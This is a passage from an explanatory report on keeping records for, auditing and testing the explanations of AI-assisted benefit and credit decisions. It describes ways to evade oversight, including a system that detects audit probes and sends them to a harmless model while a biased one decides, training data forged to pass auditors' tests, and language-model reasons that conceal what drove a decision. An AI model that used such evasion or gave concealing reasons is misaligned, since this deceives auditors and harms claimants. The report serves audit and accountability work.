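A chain of thought is useful for claims that take several steps to decide, because it can improve accuracy and may reveal a mistake. An office should treat it as a lead for the reviewer to follow up, not as the official grounds for the decision. If the full text matters, the office has a reason to prefer a model it can run itself, even though a provider that shows only summaries may offer a stronger one.

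For refusals under a rule with definite elements, the best choice is usually a form in which the model enters a finding for each element and ordinary software works out the outcome. This takes more legal work to set up and more requests to the model, but it gives the claimant specific findings to dispute. The model can write a chain of thought for each element before it enters the finding. An official can decide elements that call for judgment, such as "good cause".

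A second model is useful for putting recorded findings into plain language, but the office should not give it only a score and ask it for reasons.

Where an official makes the decision, the designer must also choose when to show them the draft. Showing it at the start saves the most time. Asking the official to record a provisional view before seeing the draft takes longer, but it preserves some of the thinking that Pasquale wants to protect, and it lets a later reviewer see whether the draft changed the result. An office that cannot spare the time could have the model find the relevant passages without recommending a decision.

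## Keeping a record while the decision is made

Suppose a benefits office refuses the warehouse worker's disability claim on 20 June, and a tribunal hears the appeal the following February. By then the file contains newer medical reports, the office has rewritten its instructions to the model, and the supplier may have replaced the model. The tribunal can find out what happened in June only if the office kept a decision record, which is the information an office stores about a decision while making it. Federal agencies in the United States have an extra reason to keep one, because courts judge their decisions on the grounds they gave at the time.

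| What to store | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Copies of the inputs as they stood | The file has changed since, so nobody can tell whether the office ignored a scan or had not yet received it |
| Versions of the model and the rules | A rerun uses the current version, and its result proves little about the old one |
| Settings, such as the instructions to the model, the passages it retrieved and the cut-off | The same model and file give a different answer, and nobody can say why |
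| The random seed, and the result of every run | An official could have rerun the software until it refused |
| The software's findings and outcome | A reviewer has nothing to compare a rerun with |
| The explanation sent to the person | The office can swap weak grounds for better ones without anyone noticing |
| Any human change, with the official's name and reasons | A reviewer blames the software for an official's mistake, or the reverse |
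| The time of each step | Nobody can show that the grounds came before the outcome, or that the official opened the file before signing |
| How and where to challenge the decision | The office cannot show that it told the person |

Many organisations store much less than this. Jankov and Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), observe that companies connecting to AI services often log the inputs and outputs but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the thresholds or any later processing.

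Software derives its random choices from a number called the seed, so the same seed gives the same choices. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) points out that without the seed, any result the process could have produced looks legitimate, however unlikely. If a model refuses a certain claim in 10% of runs, an official who runs it ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one refusal (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The official should not control the seed either. Kroll and colleagues suggest combining a number the claimant writes on the form, a secret number the office fixed in advance, and an identifier such as the claimant's social security number.

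### Language models that nobody can rerun

A seed is not enough to reproduce a language model's output on a supplier's servers. Even with the model's "temperature" set to zero, which makes it always pick the most probable token, users can get different answers to the same prompt. One reason is that computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the result. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) cites work from Thinking Machines Lab that often traces the variation to the way servers process several customers' requests together. The number of requests processed together can change the order of the additions, so the worker's result may depend partly on how busy the server was.

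These differences matter most in close cases. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared several models, processors and group sizes, and found that the variation was significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but hardly affected those near 0 or 1. Rerunning the model will therefore usually reproduce a clear refusal, but may not reproduce one that the model gave a 55% chance. Long written reasoning makes the result harder to reproduce, because one changed word can alter everything after it.

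Suppliers also withdraw models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says the company gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and that requests to a retired model fail. OpenAI also stops accepting requests to a model through its standard service after a shutdown date. *Clarification needed* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, lists 11 December 2026 as the date for gpt-5-2025-08-07, sixteen months after the date in its name. If that model were used to refuse a claim this autumn, nobody could rerun it through the standard service for a hearing next spring.

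Someone in the same thread asks which version the short name "gpt-5-mini" will lead to once the dated version is gone. An office should therefore record the dated name, although even that is not a complete safeguard. Simpson and colleagues, whose spacecraft tests came up earlier, saw a model's answers change within weeks under the same name.

An office that needs to reproduce a model's output exactly has to keep the model's files and run them itself, on a server set up to give the same result whatever else it is processing. Other offices should assume they won't be able to rerun the model, and should store its full output. If ordinary software works out the outcome from the model's findings, the office can always repeat that step. It can also run the case through the model ten times on the day of the decision and store all ten results, which would at least show a tribunal how close the decision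 was.

### Reviewability

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue that records about a single decision are not enough, because the cause of a bad decision often lies outside the model. They call a process reviewable if the organisation keeps the records that somebody would need to assess it at every stage:

- commissioning: why the office wanted the software, how it bought it, and what risks it identified
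- model building: where the data came from, how developers prepared them, and how they trained and tested the model
- decision-making: how the office set up the system, what happened in each case, and what followed from the decision
- investigation: what auditors found, and what the office disclosed to whom

The approach comes from English administrative law, in which judges generally ask whether an official followed a lawful process, not whether the outcome was right. Officials must consider everything relevant and nothing irrelevant. Cobbe and colleagues argue that a court can check much of this without understanding the model, by looking at which features the designers chose and what data the model received. For example, a court that learns the worker's June scan never reached the model has found a serious flaw.

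This works less well if the scan did reach the model, because a list of inputs does not show whether an input affected the decision. Reviewability can therefore supplement an explanation of the model but can't replace it.

Cobbe and colleagues say organisations must record what actually happens, since daily practice tends to drift from the manual. They also warn against recording everything, because huge logs are expensive to store, put private information at risk, and can make it hard for a reviewer to find what they need.

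People also adjust records to suit themselves. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. In 87 cases the organisation automatically recorded information about its system, and 23 respondents said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described colleagues who made mass changes to information to meet their targets, then reversed them after the audit. The figures are rough because the respondents came from an online recruitment platform and most had no more than five years' experience.

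### When several companies hold the evidence

Jankov and Piernot describe an AI-assisted decision as a chain of models, data sources, business rules and human interventions, often controlled by different organisations. For example, a lender might buy a score from an agency whose software runs on a second company's servers and calls a third company's language model. The lender owes the applicant an explanation, but the agency knows the scoring rule and only the third company knows which version of the language model was used. Even if each company keeps a good log, there may be no way to match the entries in one log to those in another.

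Cobbe and colleagues advise organisations to secure ways to audit suppliers and compel them to provide information. The contract should require every company in the chain to log each decision under the same case number and send back the model version and settings with each result. Suppliers should also keep their logs until the deadline for appeals has passed, and impose the same terms on their own suppliers. The lender has to arrange this before the first decision, because a court order can't recover a version number that no one stored. If a supplier refuses, the lender should ask whether it can lawfully turn anyone down based on that supplier's output.

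Split records have one advantage, which is that no single company can rewrite the whole history.

### Ten questions for a decision record

Cobbe and colleagues leave the format of the records to others. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes proposes one for cases in which somebody had to settle an open question. Brandes starts from four things a reader should be able to do with a record: explain the decision, see its limits, repeat it (or see why that is impossible) and challenge it. Ten questions follow, and leaving any of them unanswered defeats at least one of those uses. Brandes's own examples do not include benefit claims, but the questions fit the warehouse worker's case well:

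| Question | Possible answer in the worker's case |
|---|---|
| What did someone assert, and who? | The worker claims to be unable to work because of a back injury |
| Why was this not already settled? | The doctor's note predicts recovery in eight weeks, but a later scan shows disc damage |
| What material did the decision rest on? | The employer's letter, the note and the scan |
| Who or what decided? | The model made the findings, rule software worked out the outcome, and a named official signed |
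| Under which rule, and how did it apply? | The twelve-month rule; the model preferred the note to the scan |
| What is the outcome, and where and for how long does it hold? | Refusal of this claim only |
| What does the outcome not establish? | That the worker is fit for warehouse work |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | The worker recovers as the note predicted |
| Can anyone repeat the decision? | The outcome follows from the findings, but the supplier has withdrawn the model that made them |
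| On what grounds, and where, can someone challenge it? | Wrong findings or new medical evidence, at the appeals office |

Brandes requires such a record only if something was unsettled, and otherwise considers an ordinary event log enough. An office could abuse that exception. The department that ran Robodebt could have said that its debts were simple arithmetic and left nothing to settle, when the dispute was whether the arithmetic was lawful. Brandes does treat one rule-based decision as unsettled because people might dispute the rule, but answering the questions for every refusal is safer.

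### Complete records that are false or wrong

Brandes separates four properties of a record:

- conformance: the record has the required form, which software can check
- adequacy: its answers are specific enough to use, which takes a reader to judge
- fidelity: its statements about the decision are true, which takes evidence from outside the record
- merits: the decision itself was right

A sufficient record needs adequacy and fidelity. The decision it records can still be wrong, but a good record lets a reviewer find the mistake.

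Brandes wrote three fictional records to show how little a check of form can detect. They covered a label in a dataset, permission to publish an image, and a change in a clinical trial registry. Brandes then made 164 copies with one defect each. The standard check of the record format rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required part. It accepted the other 113, which had an empty answer, lacked a detail needed for that type of decision, or contained a contradiction, such as a rule that cited evidence not on the list. It also accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were blank.

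Three further checks caught the rest, as they were bound to, because Brandes designed both the checks and the defects. The test does not show how often such checks would catch errors in real records.

Two more fictional records passed every check. In one, Brandes changed a two-to-one vote on the dataset label into a unanimous one, which an investigator could detect only by comparing the record with the voting platform's log. The other truthfully records a case where the system applied the wrong rule. The rule covers only changes made after a trial has started enrolling patients, and the dates in the record show that this change was made earlier.

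### The Digital Services Act's database of reasons

A public database of statements of reasons shows what happens when organisations fill in such records in bulk. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, requires platforms to give users a statement of reasons when they restrict content or accounts. Platforms also send a version without personal data to the database, which listed more than 4.7 billion statements in mid-November 2026.

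Brandes compared the database's 35 fields with the ten questions. The fields can fully answer four: what material the platform relied on, who decided, under which rule, and with what outcome. They can partly answer two more. No field covers why the matter was unsettled, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone can repeat the decision, or how to challenge it. The last gap is less serious than it looks, because the law requires platforms to tell users directly how to challenge a decision.

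Brandes then read one real statement from each of 25 platforms. The database has a field for explaining why the content broke the rule, but 18 of the statements had no free text explaining this. When the explanation also had to include a fact about the particular item, 24 statements fell short. In the remaining statement, the platform named two permissions that a browser extension had requested but did not use, and gave this as the reason for removing it. Another platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. One platform admitted in its statement that the date given for the content was really the date of the decision, copied so that the form would upload. Both of these statements would have passed an audit that only checked whether the fields were completed.

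A language model graded the 25 statements and Brandes checked its grades, but no independent person has repeated the work. Twenty-three of the statements came from a single day, and the sample counts a small marketplace as much as a giant platform, so it cannot give a rate for the whole database. A bigger weakness in the rest of the study is that one person wrote the questions, the record format, the fictional records and the checks. Nobody has tested whether reviewers do better with these records than with ordinary ones, so the ten questions are a sensible checklist but not yet a proven method.

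### Showing that nobody changed the model or the record

Logs are ordinary files, and Kroll and colleagues note that people can easily rewrite them. A cryptographic commitment makes later changes detectable. It works like a sealed envelope:

1. Before it decides any claims, the office runs the model file and a random number, called the opening key, through a standard function that returns a short code.
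2. It publishes the code, for example in an official gazette. The code reveals nothing about the model.
3. If a dispute arises, the office gives the tribunal the file and the key. The tribunal repeats the calculation and compares the codes.

Nobody can feasibly find a different file and key that produce the same code, so a match shows that the office had this model when it published the code. The office can protect its decision records in the same way by publishing a code for each day's batch. If anyone then altered the records for an audit, the files would no longer match the code, and the change would be detected.

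Commitments take very little effort to make, but they do not show that a record was true on the day the office made it, or that the office used the committed model to decide the worker's claim. An office might also destroy its key. Kroll and colleagues suggest that a court could then assume whatever is least favorable to the office, as courts may when a party destroys evidence.

### Proving where an explanation came from

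A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. Kroll and colleagues propose that an office make separate commitments to the rule, the person's inputs and the outcome for each decision. A zero-knowledge proof can then show that the committed rule, applied to the committed inputs, gives the committed outcome. Roughly, the office breaks the calculation into many small equations, fixes all the intermediate values, and answers random checks that false values would almost certainly fail. It masks its answers so that they reveal nothing else. A proof can also show a counterfactual, such as that the person's score would have been the same if their gender had been different.

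*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) extends this to explanations. A bank first commits to its model. Each applicant then receives a decision, an explanation and a proof that the bank calculated the explanation correctly from the committed model. The explanations come from LIME, the method described earlier that tests the model on slightly altered copies of the applicant's data. A dishonest bank could choose copies that hide the importance of a feature, so the copies depend on two random numbers, one the bank fixed in advance and one from the applicant.

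Producing a proof took up to about a minute and a half on a server with 64 processors, and checking it took about an eighth of a second. At that speed, proofs for 10,000 refusals would occupy the server for more than ten days. A version of LIME that first looks for the nearest case with the opposite outcome took almost five minutes per proof. The models tested were neural networks with 16 units in each layer and groups of five or six decision trees, all vastly smaller than language models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a proof that needs less computation but has a small chance of missing a substituted model. That proof covers the model's output, not an explanation of it.

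A valid proof shows that the bank carried out the LIME approximation correctly. It does not show that the explanation is faithful, because LIME only approximates the model. It also does not show that the applicant's data were accurate or that the grounds were lawful.

Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that a bank could train a model to make biased decisions but produce harmless-looking explanations. They suggest adding a proof of how the bank trained the model. *ZKBoost* (2026) describes such proofs for a common type of decision-tree model, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) addresses them for language models.

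A bank can also cheat despite a proof of training, because it chooses the training data. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, forged training data so that an honestly trained model scored over 99% on an auditor's test cases and under 30% on fresh cases of the same kind. The attack requires knowing the test cases in advance, and six of the nine published auditing methods they examined were at least partly vulnerable. They propose testing a model only on cases that its provider had not seen when committing to it. They did not test explanations, but an auditor who checks those should take the same precaution.

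Courts need these proofs less than applicants do, because a European court can already order a company to hand over a secret model, check it against the published code and have an expert rerun the case. For applicants, who can't do this, a proof would at least assure them that the bank used the same model for the decision and the explanation. For now, an office would do best to publish commitments to its models and records, and consider zero-knowledge proofs only for small models.

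## Testing explanations that name the inputs that mattered

A decision record preserves the explanation an office gave, but that explanation may have been unfaithful from the start. Many explanations list the inputs that mattered most, such as features of a loan application or passages in a medical file. A reviewer with access to the model can test the list by changing the inputs and seeing what happens to the score.

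### How Shapley values divide a score

If a model only adds up points, each feature's contribution is the number of points it adds. Most complicated models combine features, so somebody has to decide how to divide their joint effects. SHAP, the method behind the credit example at the start of this report, uses Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a shared cost among the people who caused it.

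Suppose a model estimates the risk of default from income and missed payments alone. The analyst first picks a baseline, meaning an applicant to compare with. Here it is someone with a normal income and no missed payments. The analyst then runs the model on every mixture of the two applicants:

| Income | Missed payments | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| normal | none | 0.20 |
| low | none | 0.40 |
| normal | two | 0.30 |
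| low | two | 0.80 |

The refused applicant is in the last row, 0.60 above the baseline. On its own, low income adds 0.20 and the missed payments add 0.10, so the remaining 0.30 comes from the combination. To divide it, the method switches the features from the baseline's values to the applicant's, one at a time and in every possible order. If income goes first, it adds 0.20 and the missed payments then add 0.40. If the missed payments go first, they add 0.10 and income then adds 0.50. Each feature gets its average:

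income: (0.20 + 0.50) ÷ 2 = 0.35

missed payments: (0.40 + 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.25

The two values add up to 0.60, and each feature has received half of the joint effect.

For n features, the value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features. |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the model's score when those features have the applicant's values and the rest do not. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With 20 features there are more than a million sets, so software usually estimates the sum from a sample.

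Supporters of the method cite a theorem that the Shapley value is the only way of dividing a total that has certain sensible properties. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, reply that the theorem leaves open how to calculate v(S). Researchers calculate it in several ways, which give very different results.

### Choosing the baseline

Suppose the analyst instead compares the applicant with someone who has a low income and no missed payments. The score now rises from 0.40 to 0.80, and the whole difference is attributed to the missed payments. Income gets zero because it is the same for both people. The main reason for the refusal has disappeared from the explanation, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed.

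Both answers are correct, but they answer different questions. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which concerns models of physical systems, therefore recommends reporting the baseline with the results. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that the criteria for choosing a baseline can be unclear.

American credit law gives some guidance on choosing a baseline. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) examine a procedure proposed by Wells Fargo researchers for choosing the principal reasons for refusing credit. It calculates Shapley values against an approved applicant, who in the bank's illustration is at a favourable 75th percentile on every feature. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a baseline close to the approval line, because the refusal letter should tell people where they fell short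 of approval rather than of an excellent applicant. One of the two methods in the official commentary on Regulation B also uses a baseline near that line. Shanklin and colleagues also report that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its two circulars on complex models in 2025, but the commentary still requires accurate reasons.

Splitting a joint effect between the features that produce it can also keep an important reason out of the letter to the applicant. In one example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the risk by 4 points, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. An equal split gives the two joint features 2 points each, so a letter with room for two reasons names late payments and enquiries. But correcting either joint feature would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either of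 the features named in the letter. If the lender had recorded the credit use wrongly, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking features by what each would change on its own can also miss features that mattered. Suppose the model adds a penalty if either of two features is bad, and both are. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would attribute none of the penalty to either feature.

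Some versions of the method have no single baseline. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common ways to fill in the features outside S. One of them draws on cases that share the applicant's values for the features in S, and it can credit features that the model never uses. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a simple diabetes model that ignored seven of its ten inputs, and the ignored inputs still received non-zero values. An auditor could wrongly conclude from such figures that a lender's model uses sex, when it only uses features correlated with sex. A fixed baseline always gives unused features zero, but it can create impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with 20 years in the same job.

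### Removing the named inputs, or everything else

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two tests for explanations that consist of selected passages. Both use the score the model gives to the outcome it chose:

comprehensiveness = score on the full file − score without the named passages

sufficiency = score on the full file − score on the named passages alone

Suppose a model that scores disability claims gives refusal a score of 0.80, and the explanation names two passages from a doctor's note. The score falls to 0.35 when those passages are removed from the file, and is 0.70 when they are the only thing left in it.

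comprehensiveness = 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45

sufficiency = 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. This one does well on both measures because refusal would no longer be the model's most likely output without the two passages, and the passages alone almost reproduce the refusal.

The results are harder to interpret when the same fact appears in more than one document. If the employer's letter also says that the claimant will recover in eight weeks, removing the doctor's note may lower the score by only 0.05. The note alone can still be enough for a refusal, so sufficiency stays at 0.10. The explanation names a real ground for the refusal but only one of the two documents that could have supplied it.

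Both tests also favour long explanations. One that names the entire file has a sufficiency of zero and usually a high comprehensiveness, but the reader doesn't learn which parts mattered. DeYoung and colleagues deal with this by averaging the results for explanations of several fixed lengths, from the top 1% of the text to the top 50%. A reviewer should also run the tests on random passages of the same length. If removing random passages lowers the score by 0.40, a drop of 0.45 from removing the passages the explanation names is little evidence that they mattered more.

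### Altered files that resemble nothing real

Deleting passages leaves gaps that make the text unlike the model's training data. The score may fall because the deleted passages contained important evidence or only because the text is now strange. Tables have a similar problem, because an emptied field needs a replacement value, so the tester must again choose a baseline.

In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) ran these tests on models that read European Court of Human Rights cases and predict which articles the applicant says were violated. They compared an ordinary model with one trained under an extra penalty intended to weaken stereotypes. They trained each five times and used SHAP to find the most important tokens.

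| Average of five runs | Ordinary model | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (macro F1, higher is better) | 0.670 | 0.656 |
| Gap in predictions between groups, by gender | 0.149 | 0.156 |
| Gap in predictions between groups, by ethnicity | 0.119 | 0.117 |
| Sufficiency, keeping the top 1% of tokens | 0.129 | 0.160 |
| Sufficiency, keeping the top 10% of tokens | 0.128 | 0.180 |

Only sufficiency changed by more than the normal variation between runs; comprehensiveness hardly changed. El Kacemi and colleagues conclude that auditors must measure fairness directly, because the explanation tests showed a clear change while the gaps between groups stayed the same.

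This is good advice, but the study only partly supports it. The penalty never made the model fairer, so the results don't show whether explanations change when fairness does. The groups are also rough because the researchers assigned cases by keyword, and 931 of the 1,000 test cases fell on the same side of the gender comparison.

The sufficiency figures raise doubts about the test itself. Keeping ten times as many important tokens should bring the score closer to the original, but it made almost no difference for the ordinary model and made the match worse for the other. This is possibly because the researchers replaced all the tokens they did not keep with a placeholder, and they acknowledge that scores on such inputs may be unreliable. Their SHAP figures were also rough, because they used only 128 altered versions of texts up to 512 tokens long. However, a second method without such sampling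 also gave worse sufficiency. For a benefit file, it would be safer to remove whole documents, because real files often have a document missing.

### When tests rank explanations differently

A third test, called infidelity, applies to explanations that give each feature a number. The numbers should predict how the score changes when the inputs change:

infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

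Shanklin and colleagues constructed a model with four features to show that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can all disagree. The model gives a case 20 points. Removing one feature at a time lowers the total by 12, 3, 2 and 1 points respectively. They then scored three explanations, each of which gives all four features a number and names the top two:

| Features named | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
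|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each test gives a different top result. Removing feature 3 alone lowers the score by 2 points and removing feature 4 alone lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 19. Two letters that prove the same fact could have this effect in a benefit file. An explanation that ranks features by their separate effects would put features 3 and 4 last.

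The example is artificial, so it does not show how often real explanations would be affected, but it does mean an organisation cannot just report that its explanations passed "a faithfulness test". Shanklin and colleagues argue that the tests disagree because "faithful" does not specify what an explanation claims. A list of passages could mean that the refusal depended on them or that they were enough to cause it. Shanklin and colleagues advise choosing a test to suit the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose.

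For a refusal letter, this means choosing the test to match the letter's wording. "We would not have refused without this evidence" should be tested for comprehensiveness, "This evidence was enough for us to refuse" for sufficiency, and "your low income added 0.35 to your risk score" for infidelity. The weakness of this advice is that an organisation could look at all the results and then justify using the test it passed. An auditor should make it name the test, the baseline and the pass mark in advance.

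### Scrambling the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a different check, in which the tester replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers and produces the explanation again. If the explanation looks much the same, it cannot have depended on what the network had learned. They tried this on methods that highlight the important parts of an image. Some well-known methods, which were mostly tracing the edges of objects, gave nearly the same picture with random weights.

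A tool that highlights every diagnosis and date in a medical file, whatever the model does with them, would look sensible to a reviewer but fail this check, because scrambling the model would not change the highlights. Passing the check still proves little. LIME and SHAP calculate their figures from the model's scores, so scrambling the model will almost always change the figures, even if the original ones were misleading. The check also requires a copy of the model, so an outsider who can only submit cases cannot run it.

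Testers can also change an applicant's data slightly and check whether the explanation stays roughly the same. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) warns that after-the-fact explanations can differ dramatically between nearly identical inputs that receive the same prediction. Such a difference is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove an error, because some models do treat similar people differently.

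### Proving that some features fix the outcome

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that a program always behaves in a certain way. They can prove that a set of features S fixes the outcome for an applicant x:

decision(x′) = decision(x) for every possible applicant x′ with the same values as x on S

The loan scorecard from earlier is simple enough to do this by hand. The applicant needed 50 points and got 5 for missed payments, 15 for debt, 12 for time in job and 10 for time at address. If the first three stay as they are and time at address gets its maximum of 13, the total is

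5 + 15 + 12 + 13 = 45

The lender refuses however long the applicant has been at their address, so these three features fix the outcome. All three are needed. If time in job could also vary, for example, the total could reach 5 + 15 + 19 + 13 = 52. Missed payments, debt and time at address also fix the outcome, since the most the applicant could then get is 5 + 15 + 19 + 10 = 49.

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, and the answers that led to the refusal are already such a proof. For a neural network, a program called a solver searches for a counterexample, which is an applicant who matches on S but gets a different decision. If the solver proves that none exists, the explanation is certain, and no baseline or sampling is needed. The search quickly becomes impractical as networks grow, so these proofs are realistic for trees, rule lists and small networks, but not for a language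 model that processes a whole file.

A proof has to cover every possible applicant, including absurd ones, so the set may contain features that would not matter for any real person. The lender can also choose which proof to send. On the scorecard, it could send a letter naming time in job or one naming time at address, and either would be correct. Proofs are most useful for the narrower question of whether a particular feature made a difference. If everything except sex fixes the outcome, then the applicant's recorded sex made no difference to this decision, although other features may still have acted as proxies for it.

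### Hiding a biased model

LIME and SHAP run a model on artificial cases, and a dishonest deployer can take advantage of this. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a system with three parts:

- a biased model that decides by race or gender alone
- a harmless model that uses neither
- a detector trained to distinguish real cases from artificial ones

A system can hide a biased model by using it to decide real cases and sending artificial cases to a harmless model. LIME and SHAP test a system with artificial cases that they generate, so their explanations mostly describe the harmless model.

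Slack and colleagues tested this on records of criminal defendants, American communities and German loan applicants. They built one version of the system to fool LIME and another to fool SHAP. The first two columns of figures show how often a harmless feature replaced race or gender as the most important one:

| Records | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Decisions that still matched the biased model (SHAP version) |
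|---|---|---|---|
| 6,172 defendants | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| 1,994 communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 1,000 loan applicants | 91% | 85% | 80% |

In the LIME version, every decision matched the biased model's. For one defendant, the weight LIME gave to race went from −0.42 to zero, while the weight it gave to an irrelevant feature went from zero to 0.42. The trick worked somewhat less well on SHAP, succeeding for only 67% of defendants and 71% of communities when the harmless model used two features instead of one.

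The version built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so an auditor who uses both methods has a better chance of noticing the deception. Changing SHAP's settings did not help. *SHLIME* (2025) looks for a defence within the explanation methods, but avoiding artificial cases altogether is safer. The cryptographic proofs described in the previous section would not help if they show only that the bank ran LIME correctly.

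The most useful evidence is a set of real decisions with each person's sex or ethnic group, which the auditor may have to obtain or estimate. In these experiments, a simple comparison of outcomes between groups would have revealed the bias, because the biased model based its decisions only on sex or ethnic group.

The auditor should also take real files and change only the recorded sex. The altered files still look like real ones, which makes them hard for the detector to identify. This test will not reveal a model that discriminates through other features, so the auditor also needs the comparison of outcomes.

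Finally, the auditor needs access to the whole decision system, not just a way to submit cases. The detector and the two models may be visible in the code, though a determined deployer could hide them by merging them into one network. The organisation must also show that the system it handed over is the one that made the real decisions. It could do this, for example, with a commitment published in advance.

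### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

Even a faithful explanation may not help someone overturn a decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that popular explanation methods do not give sufficient grounds for doing so. The paper deals mainly with decisions that are wrong by the lender's own standard. A loan refusal is wrong in this sense if the applicant's true chance of repaying, given the facts the model considers, is above the lender's cut-off.

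In the main example from Freiesleben and colleagues, a decision tree trained on German loan records refuses an applicant who wants to borrow 1,344 marks but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Nobody would expect a slightly larger loan to be safer, so the model seems to be wrong about at least one of the two amounts. But the mistake may be the approval, in which case the refusal was correct. They prove that a counterfactual statement of this kind shows only that there is an error somewhere near the applicant. They prove similar results for LIME and for Anchors, which looks for a rule under which nearby cases almost always get the same decision.

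The proofs are convincing, but they cover less than the paper's general conclusion about explainable AI. None of the theorems is about Shapley values, although Freiesleben and colleagues believe their conclusion also holds for methods they did not analyse. The tree in their example is also a poor model. It classified about 68% of the test cases correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct in about 70% of them.

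More importantly, reviewers often don't need to know whether the applicant would have repaid. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out discrimination, but in Svea Ekonomi's case it was enough to show that the applicant would have got the loan if he had been a woman. A court that reviews a public body's decision for arbitrariness can also set it aside and send it back without deciding what the right decision was. The 1,344-mark refusal would be strong evidence in such a case.

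Freiesleben and colleagues recommend three other kinds of evidence. The first is a factual error in the person's data, with a rerun showing that correcting it would reverse the decision. An explanation can help the person find such an error. If a letter mentions two missed payments, for example, the applicant knows which entry to check. The second is relevant evidence that the model never used, such as early drafts from a student whom software has flagged for cheating.

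The third is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose a lender trains 100 models on the same data, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, and 30 of them approve the applicant while 70 refuse. At least 30 models are wrong, whichever decision is correct, so Freiesleben and colleagues infer that the chance of a wrong decision is at least 30%. However, this is the chance that a model picked at random gets the case wrong, before anyone knows what it decided. Once the lender's own model has refused, the 30 approvals do not prove that the refusal was a mistake, but they show that it depended partly on luck, which is a good reason for an official to examine the case.

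## Testing explanations written in ordinary language

In CK's case, anyone could see that the explanation did not fit the decision, because CK had a very good credit profile but was refused. A language model's written reasons nearly always fit its verdict, so a tester has to look for mismatches by changing something and running the model again. For most of the tests below, the tester only needs to submit files and read the replies. Cutting or corrupting a chain of thought also requires a way to edit it, and examining the model's internal activity requires the model's own files.

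### Changing one fact: a nationality audit

Suppose a benefits office uses a language model to decide claims for a benefit that does not depend on nationality. An auditor takes 40 real files, changes the claimant's nationality in a copy of each, and runs both versions. The decision changes in twelve pairs. In three of those pairs, the model's stated reasons for at least one version include nationality. In the other nine, the reasons for both versions omit it.

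decisions that flipped: 12 ÷ 40 = 30%

flips that the reasons conceal: 9 ÷ 12 = 75%

The second figure excludes the 28 pairs that did not flip, because there may have been no influence to mention. "Conceal" describes the text and does not imply intent. With only twelve flips, the 95% confidence interval for the 75% figure is about 43% to 95%.

Some of the flips may be due to chance. If a model refuses a borderline claim in 55% of runs, two runs of the same file will disagree 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 49.5% of the time. The auditor should therefore run the original files twice. If ten of those 40 pairs disagree with nothing changed, twelve flips are very weak evidence that changing the files affected the decisions.

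The direction of the flips is also evidence. If nationality made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way. All twelve would go the same way in only about one in 2,000 audits, a split at least as uneven as ten to two would occur about 4% of the time, and one at least as uneven as nine to three about 15% of the time. This calculation, known as McNemar's test, misses a model that treats a nationality harshly in some kinds of claim and generously in others.

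An audit with no flips at all would prove less than it seems to. If the true rate were 7.5%, the chance of seeing no flips in 40 files would be

(1 − 0.075)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.04

So at 95% confidence, the auditor can rule out only rates above about 7.5%. An office that decides 100,000 similar claims a year could still be deciding thousands of them differently because of nationality. When no file flips, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of files, so lowering it to 1% takes 300 files.

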